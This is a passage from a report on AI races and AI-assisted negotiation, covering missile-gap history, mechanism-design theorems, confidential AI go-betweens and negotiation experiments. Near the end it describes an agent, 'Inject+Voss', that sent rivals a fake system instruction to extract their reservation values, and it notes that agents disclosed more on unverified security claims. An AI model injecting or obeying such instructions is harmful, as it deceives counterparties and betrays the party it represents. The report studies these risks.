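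Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the totals for that year as 40 American long-range missiles and 4 Soviet ones. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the American advantage public. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the attackers had used.

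The American build-up continued even after the new estimate ended the fear that Moscow was ahead. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, so it built nearly all of them after that estimate. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the force had grown larger than the country needed. He explained that planners in 1961 knew the Soviet Union had few missiles but could build many more, and they had insured against that possibility.

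This weakens Emery-Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength. They also say that Soviet leaders built slowly because they knew they were ahead, but that is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union having 4 missiles to the United States' 40.

Historians disagree about the effect on Khrushchev. He had always known roughly how few missiles he had, but now he knew that Washington knew too, and his bluff no longer protected him. In the spring of 1962 he decided to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities. That was a much quicker way to narrow the gap than building long-range missiles at home.

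Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, thought the missile imbalance was central to the decision. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow also give it great weight, along with Khrushchev's wish to force a settlement over Berlin. John Lewis Gaddis emphasizes Cuba itself more, whose revolutionary government the United States had tried to overthrow in April 1961. Khrushchev mentions both the defence of Cuba and the balance of missiles in his memoirs. He may well have had all these motives, so it is hard to say whether he would have kept missiles out of Cuba if Gilpatric had said nothing.

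Even so, the case fits poorly with the view that a wide, public gap calms both sides, since the leader kept building and the laggard took an enormous risk. It also fits poorly with Kreps's inclusion of Cuba among the crises that grew out of uncertainty about the other side. By October 1962 both governments had a fair idea of who led in long-range missiles, though they were badly wrong about other things. Khrushchev misjudged how Kennedy would react, and Washington did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons.

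### When an estimate calms a race

A clear estimate is most likely to help when it reveals a gap too wide for the trailing side to close by cutting corners on safety. It is unclear whether the gap between the United States and China is that wide. DeepSeek's founder has estimated it at six to 18 months. An American developer with an 18-month lead might have time for a long series of safety tests, but one with a six-month lead might feel it had no time for them. An AI analyst could therefore slow the race by narrowing the estimate to 18 months, or speed it up by narrowing it to six.

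Whether the gap is shrinking or widening also matters. When m is 5, a gap of 0.9 brings a 15% risk of disaster, but if the laggard halves the gap, the risk rises to 44%. A leader that sees this coming may hurry while it is still ahead or, in the worst case, attack to stop the laggard. If the gap is widening, the laggard may gamble before it is too late, as Khrushchev perhaps did. An estimate therefore has to include a credible forecast to be reassuring, and McNamara's planners had none in 1961, although they had a good count of Soviet missiles.

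How much a lead is worth may matter more than either. In the close race between A at 1.5 and B at 1.4, enmity (the harm a state suffers if it loses) was 0.9, and A's safety was only 0.11. If enmity were 0.2, A could raise its safety to 0.5 with B still watching. A promise to share the gains from AI would reduce the harm of losing if both sides trusted it, and Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons might do the same if leaders accepted it. It could therefore be safer for negotiators to settle what the loser keeps before publishing a joint estimate of who is winning.

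The effect also depends on who sees the estimate. In the next table, enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, as in the first example. When only one state learns its rival's capability, the rival doesn't suspect it:

| Who learns the rival's capability | Chance of disaster if A has 1.5 and B has 1.4 | Chance of disaster if A has 1.0 and B has 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 21% | 47% |
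| Only A | 16% | 5% |
| Only B | 31% | 47% |
| Both, and each knows that the other knows | 89% | 0% |

If only the leader knows how far ahead it is, it can be more careful, because it knows exactly how much caution it can take without losing its lead. If only the state that is behind knows the gap, it may cut just enough corners on safety to overtake. A close race becomes extremely dangerous only when both know the gap and each expects the other to act on that knowledge.

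If only the estimates that showed a wide gap were published, a rival that understood this policy would take silence to mean that the gap was narrow.

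## Can a confidential AI go-between find a deal without revealing secrets?

If publishing estimates of relative power can intensify a race, rivals might prefer to tell a neutral AI intermediary, in confidence, the worst terms each would accept. The intermediary would check whether those terms left room for a deal and, if so, reveal only a proposal.

In the first example, A's limit was 0.5 and B's was 0.7. If both sides know that the system splits the difference, a proposal of 0.6 reveals B's limit, because A can double 0.6 and subtract its own 0.5 to get 0.7. To prevent this, the system could test a single division fixed in advance, such as 0.6. A would then learn only that B's limit is at least 0.6.

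An answer of "no overlap" also reveals something, and a government that could keep trying new figures would soon find its rival's limit, so the system would have to restrict the number of attempts. Even a system that leaks nothing has to rely on what the two sides tell it, which may be deliberately false.

### Why the parties would still exaggerate

If A claims to need 0.65, the proposal rises from 0.6 to 0.675. If B also claims that it would concede no more than 0.55, the system finds no overlap. The two sides then miss a deal even though their true limits overlap by 0.2 and the system has revealed neither side's secrets.

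*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed this problem for a buyer and a seller who submit sealed offers. Suppose the seller is state A, which could delay an AI project in return for a concession from the buyer, state B. The harm to A from the delay and the benefit to B are each between 0 and 1. All amounts are equally likely, and each side knows only its own. If B's offer is higher than A's demand, they make a deal at the average of the two.

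Suppose A would lose 0.4 from the delay. If B always offered the full value of the delay, A would gain 0.09 on average by demanding 0.4 and 0.12 by demanding 0.6. The higher demand fails more often but gains A more when it succeeds. B has the same reason to understate what the delay is worth. Once each side allows for the other's misstatement, A demands two thirds of its loss plus 1/4, and B offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. If A would lose 0.4 and the delay is worth 0.6 to B, A demands 0.52 and B offers 0.48. A's demand exceeds B's offer, so they miss a deal that would have left them 0.2 better off in total.

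With these strategies, the two sides trade only when B's value exceeds A's cost by at least 1/4. They miss 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. In the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants also captured a large part of the gains, and their offers broadly followed the same straight-line pattern.

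A cruder system would fix the price at 0.5 and ask each side only whether it accepted. Neither could gain by lying, and a deal would reveal only that A's cost was below 0.5 and B's value above it. This system would capture 75% of the possible gains. Splitting the difference captures 84%, but each side can work out the other's true figure from the price.

### A limit that better software cannot remove

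In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that even a cleverer intermediary, one that tried to correct for the exaggeration, would not be enough. Any bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which both sides report honestly to a coordinator, which then exaggerates on their behalf. Myerson and Satterthwaite could therefore cover every possible procedure by studying only these honest versions.

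Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value, which is independent of the other's.
- Each value could lie anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal would serve both.
- Neither side minds risk for its own sake.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can both make honesty each side's best choice and produce a deal whenever one would benefit both. In the example of the delayed project, the best possible procedure achieves 27/32 of the gains. An AI intermediary could search faster than a human, but it could not exceed that limit.

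An outside subsidy would remove the limit. The intermediary could pay A what the delay is worth to B, and charge B only what the delay costs A. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. If the cost is 0.4 and the value 0.6, A receives 0.6, B pays 0.4 and the outsider adds 0.2. The subsidy would average 1/6, as much as the deals are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The rivals could also cheat the outsider by agreeing to report a cost of 0 and a value of 1.

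The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the theorem can fail when the two sides' information is correlated, or when they can trade any quantity instead of all or nothing. The second exception might apply to AI, because a delay can last any number of months. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) found that an efficient settlement is always possible when a mediator meets the parties separately and helps each gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. A single round of reports cannot guarantee this. Governments may well be unsure what a slower AI race would be worth to them, but a system that helps them work it out could also influence the answer.

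The theorem also applies only if it is uncertain whether any deal would serve both sides. The simplest model of war has no such uncertainty. If both states agree that A would win with probability 0.6, the smallest share of the stakes A would accept is below 0.6 and the largest share B would concede is above it, whatever their costs of fighting. An intermediary could propose giving A a 0.6 share without asking either state anything. But an AI race may have no bargaining range, so the theorem's negative result applies in full.

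### Mediators with nothing of their own to add

States often fight even when they could easily find a division that suits both, because one of them hopes for more. Fey and Ramsay (2010) asked in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* whether a mediator who carries messages between rival states can help.

In a version of their example, A would win a war with probability 0.4 and would lose 0.1 by fighting. B would lose either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can make one demand, either for 0.5, which B will always accept, or for 0.9, which B will accept only if it would lose 0.5 by fighting. The larger demand is worth 0.6 to A on average, more than the certain 0.5, so A makes it despite a 50% risk of war.

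A mediator could talk to B in private. If the mediator passes on what B says, a high-cost B will claim that its cost is low, because A would then demand 0.5 instead of 0.9, so A learns nothing from the message. If the mediator keeps B's answer secret, B can safely be honest, but A again learns nothing and demands 0.9. The mediator could recommend giving A 0.4, which both would prefer to war, but A would refuse because it expects 0.6 from gambling.

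Fey and Ramsay proved that when the uncertainty is about costs or resolve, a mediator who knows only what the two sides report can achieve nothing that they could not achieve by talking directly. This holds for any number of meetings, public or private, and whatever the mediator wants. The proof assumes that the mediator cannot reward or punish anyone or change the rules of the bargaining, and that either side can always choose war over a settlement.

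The theorem does not apply to a mediator that has its own source of information. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates told the leaders of India and Pakistan what US intelligence and war games had concluded about the consequences of a war. Fey and Ramsay also cite a 2008 study by Savun, which estimated that mediation succeeds 1.4% of the time when the mediator has no independent information and 39.7% when it has a great deal. Savun measured information by the mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the disputants. Those ties also give the mediator influence, so information may not explain the whole difference.

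Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite a simulation in which 212 students bargained over a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators of this kind did not improve the students' results or shorten the crisis, but pairs who had one reached agreement more often than pairs without a mediator, which fits the theory less well.

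An AI intermediary that only interviewed two governments would face the same difficulty, but if it tested their models in a secure enclave, it would have its own evidence, at least about what those models could do.

### How a mediator can keep a strong state guessing

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reached a more hopeful result in *Mediation and Peace*. In their model, each side's secret is its strength rather than its costs, and the mediator makes peace more likely by leaving a strong state unsure whether its rival is weak.

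In an example that fits their model, war reduces the value of a prize from 1 to 0.7. Each of two states is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state would take the whole 0.7 from a weak one, while two equally matched states would get 0.35 each on average. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects 0.525 from war and would refuse an equal split, which gives it only 0.5.

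The mediator asks each state in private whether it is strong, and follows rules that both know:

- If both report weakness, it proposes an equal split.
- If one reports strength and the other weakness, it proposes 0.7 for the strong state 62.5% of the time and an equal split otherwise.
- If both report strength, it proposes an equal split half the time. Otherwise it quits, and the two states fight.

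A strong state that is offered half puts the chance that its rival is weak at 43%. At those odds, fighting would also bring it half on average, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak state does not gain by claiming to be strong. The lie would bring it more if its rival were weak, but if its rival were strong, the mediator might quit and leave it in a war it would lose.

| How the two states negotiate | Risk of war |
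|---|---|
| Someone proposes an equal split without asking about strength | 75% |
| The states tell each other their strength, in the best honest arrangement | 20% |
| The states tell a confidential mediator | 12.5% |

The mediator must be willing to quit while a deal is still possible, even though its aim is peace. If it never quit, weak states would all claim to be strong. A human mediator may find this hard to do. A program could follow a rule for when to quit exactly, but the two governments might undermine the threat of quitting by starting a second program as soon as the first one stopped.

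Hörner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Fey and Ramsay to the kind of secret being kept. If B is hiding its strength, a vague proposal leaves A unsure how well it would do in a war, which can make A more cautious, but if B is hiding only its costs of fighting, A's prospects don't depend on the secret. A go-between may therefore be more useful when rivals are unsure of each other's AI capabilities than when they are unsure how much risk the other will accept. Hörner and colleagues also compared their mediator with a simple exchange of messages, so longer direct talks might provide some of the mediator's benefit.

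### A computer mediator in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this model with people. Pairs of participants divided a resource, and each participant knew only their own strength. Some pairs sent messages directly to each other. Others sent them to a computer that followed the best rules Hörner and colleagues had found, and the researchers told participants the rules.

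Participants were more honest with the computer and more willing to admit weakness, but they avoided conflict no more often than those who talked directly.

One reason is that the same rules allow several stable patterns of behaviour, some much less honest and peaceful than others. Another is that the best pattern is fragile. In the example above, a strong state that is offered half expects to do equally well by accepting or fighting. If even a few weak states lie, its rival is slightly more likely to be weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. If strong states then refuse every equal split, the risk of war rises from 12.5% to about 44%. Participants refused less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit.

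Two thirds of the weaker participants earned within 5% of the most they could have earned, so they had little incentive to correct mistakes that led to many more conflicts. Casella and colleagues recommend designs that still work when people behave slightly differently from the theory. AI delegates might follow the intended strategy more closely than students do, but a government would have to let them, and one stubborn minister could cause the same small deviation.

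### Should the go-between be neutral?

Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that some bias can help a mediator, although governments would probably insist on a neutral system. In his model, the mediator has its own information about how costly B would find a war. If A believes that B's costs are low, it makes a more generous offer and peace becomes more likely. A neutral mediator that cares only about peace would therefore tell A that B's costs are low whether or not this was true, and A would ignore it. A mediator that leans towards A is more believable, because it would not ask A to give up more than necessary. Kydd found that the bias must be large enough to make the mediator credible, but not too large.

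As Fey and Ramsay point out, this works only if the mediator already knows B's costs. B would not reveal them to a mediator if A would act on what the mediator said. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) also gives evidence against using a biased mediator. It uses a model and data on past conflicts, and concludes that impartial mediators generally do better.

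An AI trained to get as many signatures as possible would have the same credibility problem as Kydd's neutral peacemaker, because it would have a reason to exaggerate B's toughness. A better design would give the system no stake in the outcome. Fey and Ramsay note that A can believe a mediator that has its own information, is unbiased, and is indifferent between war and peace. A would have to guess at a human mediator's motives, whereas both governments could at least inspect a program's instructions. However, inspecting a large AI model does not reveal everything it will do.

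### Delegates, a mediator and a locked room

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a confidential AI go-between might work. Each party tells its own AI delegate what it wants, and the delegate asks questions when it is unsure. The delegates then communicate through a neutral mediator, which can hear private information from any party and looks for deals that all of them would like. Each delegate brings the mediator's proposal back to its own party and explains how hard it would be to get a better deal.

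A trusted third party could run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that everyone can read. It accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes be worthwhile, as impossibility theorems show, and aims for a system in which lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise. This aim is reasonable because the sealed-bid example still captured 84% of the gains, though the missing 16% could include the one deal that mattered.

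Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes use "isn't possible today". It also warns that a delegate might tell its party what the party wants to hear instead of serving its interests, and that companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, or conspirators could use it to plan a coup. It expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, and suggests starting with small disputes, such as the temperature of an office.

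*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a confidential AI go-between for selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an invention before anyone will pay for it, but a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. For example, the clockmaker John Harrison showed his marine chronometer to British officials in the 18th century and then struggled for decades to collect his reward.

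In one design, a buyer's and a seller's AI agents run inside a secure enclave. The seller's agent reveals the invention, the buyer's agent evaluates it, and they bargain over a price within the buyer's budget. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either declines, the enclave deletes the whole session.

Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 to the buyer but only 0.4 to the seller working alone. Without protection, the seller keeps the invention secret and gets 0.4. In the enclave, the two agents split the extra 0.4 equally, so the buyer pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. The agents may make mistakes, but the buyer's budget limits any overpayment, and the seller's agent can reject a price that is too low.

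This solves a different problem from the one in the sealed-bid example. The seller's agent shows the actual invention, so the buyer's agent does not have to trust its description. Two states could use the same arrangement to trade a method for keeping AI under control or details of a software flaw. But neither state's agent can inspect how willing the other government is to compromise. Deleting the conversation stops a rival from exploiting an honest answer after the talks fail, but it gives neither side a reason to be honest while they bargain over terms.

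Stephenson and colleagues also accept that enclaves can fail. They propose dividing a secret among enclaves from several providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe as long as the risk of punishment outweighs each provider's share of its value. By their formula, if three providers would have to collude and each has an even chance of being caught, the enclaves can protect a secret worth up to 21 times the penalty each provider would face. With one provider, the limit equals the penalty.

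That reasoning works for companies that fear lawsuits, but much less well if one of the negotiating governments wants the secret, because that government might reward a provider in its own country for stealing it. If the provider faces no penalty, the formula gives a limit of zero. Using providers in neutral countries would help if both sides could find enough of them and trusted their hardware.

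### Can an AI agent tell when it is safe to talk?

Even a perfect enclave is of little use if the AI agents inside do not trust it. A model runs the same way in an enclave as on an ordinary server, so it has to rely on what someone tells it about where it is running.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten AI models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about one of ten inventions. The researchers varied what they told it about security, ran each combination five times, and had another model score how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The 2,000 runs gave these averages:

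| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and a technical check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models sensibly became more guarded after a failed check, but a successful check had mixed effects. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53.

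The second row is more worrying for a government. An unsupported assurance raised disclosure by almost half, so a rival might obtain secrets just by telling an agent that the enclave was secure. Officials could reduce this risk by checking the enclave themselves and then telling their agent what it may reveal.

The agents did not run in a real enclave, and the checks were simulated. Bottazzi and Park explain that they could not have read the answers to score them if the enclave had been real. They also treat greater disclosure as a sign that a model believes disclosure is safe, although a model might disclose less for other reasons. Some of the ten models were already old in March 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

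The idea for the study came from a trial with *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. When AI players could negotiate in secret, with nothing to lose if the talks failed, they formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more alliances.

### Improving a deal after the price is set

A neutral intermediary may get more honest answers if it waits until the parties have made a deal. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this in 1985 and called it a "post-settlement settlement". The two sides first bargain in the usual way. The intermediary then interviews each side privately and suggests a new agreement, which replaces the old one only if both accept.

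Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried this with an AI as the helper. They recruited 344 adults in the United States to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants received $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final agreement was for them. The researchers told them that they were not competing for this bonus and both could earn it.

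Of the 344 participants, 319 reached an agreement. In the control group, that agreement was final. In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It could read their agreement and earlier messages but not the confidential instructions each had received. A second AI agent then used both interviews to write a revised agreement.

Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. On a scale from 1 to 7, average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 in the group with the AI and 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). Participants who had the AI also rated the agreement 0.71 points fairer and their satisfaction with the process 0.64 points higher. They did not rate the agreement as clearer or easier to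 carry out.

The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It also added terms such as when the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer and what the seller would guarantee. Every revision included such terms, compared with 16% of the agreements that the same pairs had reached by themselves.

Yang and Nyarko explain why people could safely be more open at this stage. Suppose the buyer urgently needs the domain for a product launch. Before the price is set, she hides her deadline because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Afterwards, the seller can't raise the price without her consent, so she can mention the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. The seller may also want a quick sale but have hidden this for the same reason. If the revision is no better for her, she can keep the original deal.

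Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment that also supports this explanation. Suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred, but only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction. Winning suppliers recommended it 94% of the time afterwards. But the two sides still have to divide whatever the revision adds, so they still have some reason to exaggerate. A seller who would happily transfer the domain tomorrow might present the transfer as a favour and ask for something in return.

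Earlier software was much less successful. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements improved them after settling. Those systems relied on numerical preferences that people had entered before negotiating, and the two sides had to reopen talks to change anything. The AI asked each person in ordinary language what they currently wanted and wrote the new terms itself, so they only had to answer questions and then accept or refuse.

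### What a web domain can teach diplomats

The experiment does not separate the effect of the new terms from that of the attention participants received. The control group had no interview, and the other participants knew that an AI would look for "win-win improvements". Some may have been more satisfied because they had been listened to, or accepted a revision because they expected it to be good. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest interviewing the control group too. They measured satisfaction immediately and did not check whether the new terms proved valuable later. The experiment had no human mediator for comparison, so it does not show that the AI did better than a person would have.

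The experiment also did not test whether the AI could keep a secret from a determined opponent. A revision can itself reveal a secret. For example, if it requires a transfer within three days, the seller can guess that the buyer is in a hurry. This does little harm in a one-time domain sale between strangers, but American and Chinese negotiators meet repeatedly, and each side could use what it inferred from one agreement to demand more in the next.

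The original deal also protects people better than it protects states. In the experiment, the first agreement stood unless both sides replaced it, but a state can threaten to break an agreement. If states A and B have settled on 0.6 and B then admits that it would have conceded 0.7, A could threaten to abandon the agreement unless it gets more. Disclosure after a deal between states is safe only if A would lose more by breaking the deal than it could gain by using B's secret.

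The method also works only by improving an existing deal, so it cannot help rivals who have failed to agree on anything. Washington and Beijing already have a deal to open a channel for AI incidents. It leaves gaps, such as who would staff the channel and which incidents would count, that resemble the terms the AI added to the domain sales. A go-between could ask both governments about these gaps with less risk than asking how much either would give up to slow the race. Some answers would still be sensitive, since a government that asks to exclude a certain kind of accident could reveal that it may have had one.

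## What happens when people negotiate with AI help?

A government could use AI to help its own negotiators without confiding in a neutral system. Researchers have tested such help on volunteers, mostly in small trading games. Their experiments measure how many deals people reach, how much those deals are worth to all parties combined, and how much of that value the assisted side gets. AI can improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

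### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 online volunteers three kinds of AI help in the same game. They played in groups of three, starting with chips of several colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Chips of other colours were worth between $0.10 and $1.00, with different values for each player that the others could not see. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain if the first traded a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and earned a bonus based on their gains.

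Each group played one game with each of three kinds of AI help, all provided by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could not veto its choice. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn.

| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Accepted trades | Joint gain per trade | Change in the group's total gain |
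|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 324 | $2.94 | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 372 | $2.82 | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 352 | $3.20 | +8.4 points |

The last column is in percentage points of the largest gain a group could have made. Groups without AI captured 54% of that gain. Groups with the coach made the most trades, but the delegate's trades were worth more, and groups with the delegate gained the most overall.

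The evidence for that gain is weak. If the delegate had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 3% of the time. After a correction for testing three kinds of help, the figure is 10%, above the usual 5% cutoff. The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so they may also have differed in other ways.

Players who preferred the advisor often mentioned control. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." The researchers deliberately did not tell anyone how well the AI played, so players had little reason to trust it with every decision. The AI was also not hugely better than the players. When the AI agents played only each other, they captured 60% of the possible gains.

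Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because people only partly used the help they got from the advisor and the coach. Players changed 29% of the advisor's proposals before submitting them, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Only 31% of the coach's users revised an offer after getting its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first choice 96% of the time.

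That explains only part of the gap. Players made 158 successful trades with the advisor's help, worth $3.20 each, and the delegate made nearly the same number, 160, worth $3.29 each. Almost nine tenths of the difference between the two sets of games came from trades that people proposed by themselves. There were 186 of these in the delegate games, worth $3.11 each, and 157 in the advisor games, worth $2.68 each.

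The delegates' good offers may have led everyone else to make better ones. But better players may also have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control. Time pressure could have mattered too, because the AI took about 11 of the 60 seconds allowed for a turn, which left less time to consider its advice.

The experiment does not show whether AI wins its user a larger share, because everyone in a group had access to the same help. There was no sign that the delegates exploited players who never let the delegate propose a trade, since those players earned slightly more than the others.

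### Preparing people to bargain

The coach in the chip game had only seconds to give advice. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested coaching before a negotiation. The researchers asked 267 people to prepare for a difficult conversation at work, such as asking for time off from a boss they had been on bad terms with for two months. Trucey, an AI coach that the researchers had built on negotiation theory, helped 134 of them prepare by giving advice in stages and then playing the boss in a rehearsal. Another 66 used ordinary ChatGPT, and 67 read a handbook.

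Trucey reduced fear slightly more than ChatGPT did, by 0.23 standard deviations. People found the handbook easier to use than either AI system and felt more empowered with it. Some of the 15 people interviewed valued the chance to rehearse but found the AI's advice wordy and scattered, whereas they could read the handbook at their own pace and go back to it.

The study's participants did not go on to hold the negotiation, so the study measured how ready they felt but none of the three outcomes. Diplomats already have briefing books and colleagues who can play the other side. An AI coach would have to improve on those, which is harder than improving on no preparation.

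Coaching might be more useful when circumstances change during the talks. Urmi (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, studied such a change in 50 pairs of people, with no AI involved. One person in each pair played an employer and the other a job candidate, and they negotiated salary, bonus, stock options and holidays over six rounds. After the third round, one of them privately learned of a better alternative if the talks failed, which raised that person's reservation value. A secret AI breakthrough during talks between states would have the same effect.

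Afterwards, the share of people's behaviour that involved arguing for their own positions rose by 10 percentage points, and they switched less between cooperative and competitive approaches. Those who shifted most in this direction reported worse rapport, even after the analysis controlled for how well they had done. But the shift was not reliably related to the value of the deal, either for one person or for the pair.

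Every pair experienced the change, so the study cannot separate its effect from the ordinary tendency of talks to toughen as a deadline approaches. The finding gives designers of AI coaches a goal, which is for the coach to notice when a conversation has hardened and suggest how to reverse that. No one has tested in that setting whether a coach could do this or whether it would lead to better deals.

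### How AI delegates bargain with each other

The comparison groups in the chip game came from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which 216 people played without AI. Groups of AI agents then played from the same starting positions. Some groups used general language models, and others used Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that inferred a player's values from each acceptance or refusal. People played only with people, and each kind of AI played only with its own kind.

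People and OpenAI's GPT-4o captured similar shares of the possible gains, between 54% and 69% depending on the number of colours. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%, and the Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals by bargaining very differently. People tended to offer equal swaps, one chip for one chip, apparently because these seemed fair. The language models made generous offers, occasionally giving five chips for one, which other copies of the same model readily accepted. These trades often left them without the chips for a better trade later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, yet their groups made the largest joint gains. So a delegate whose offers are usually accepted is not necessarily a good one.

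A generous delegate might also give too much away to a tougher opponent. Qian and colleagues could not test this because they never mixed the players, but other work gives some grounds for concern. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied which side had better alternatives and more time, and most models largely ignored the difference. Weak sellers still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one, which a government in a strong position would not want from its delegate.

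Delay can reduce the gains from bargaining even when nearly every negotiation succeeds. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), an AI seller bargained with an AI buyer that alone knew how much its customers wanted. Across 9,840 negotiations among nine models, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before counting delay, captured 95.4% of the possible joint gains. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, when fully rational players would have needed 1.25, and the extra delay reduced the gains by between 21% and 34%. Each extra round would also hurt states in an AI race, because they would keep racing while their delegates negotiated.

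### Warmth wins deals, dominance wins share

How an AI negotiator bargains depends partly on its instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained in pairs over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, for a total of 180,098 negotiations, including a preliminary round. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs).

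Warm agents reached more deals, which is why they also created more joint value in the two contract negotiations. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth made no significant difference to joint value, and warm agents earned fewer points for themselves. Dominant agents took a larger share when they reached a deal, but they also had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end with no agreement.

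Whether warmth or dominance works better depends on how much each affects the chance of a deal and the share of the gains. Suppose a warm delegate reaches a deal 90% of the time and takes 45% of the gains, while a dominant one reaches a deal 70% of the time and takes 55%. The warm delegate averages 40.5% of the gains and the dominant one 38.5%. If a breakdown in talks also brings a risk of war or an accident, the case for warmth is stronger.

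The designers chose their agents' traits, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Most agents had no information about each other's methods, and none faced consequences from its reputation afterwards. A state known to use a very accommodating delegate might face tougher demands the next time.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to win value even for itself. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport first, then used what it had learned to press for every concession it could get. It did well at reaching deals, creating joint value and winning value for itself. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, priorities and limits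 before each of nearly 400 negotiations and hid that reasoning from its opponents.

One of the best agents at winning value, "Inject+Voss", cheated. It sent its opponent a fake system instruction to list three offers, from the opening one to the final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Many agents complied, revealing their reservation value. The agent lost points in the competition because the trick left opponents very dissatisfied, but a government might not mind an opponent's dissatisfaction in a single important negotiation.

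Newer models may be harder to fool this way, though a hostile intelligence service would try harder than a competitor on a negotiation course. A government could protect itself by not telling the delegate its true limit. The delegate might then turn down deals the government would have accepted, so officials would have to check its refusals as well as its agreements.

### When one side has the better AI

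In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how an AI interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the agents then bargained without further human involvement. In the version where people exchanged the actual goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

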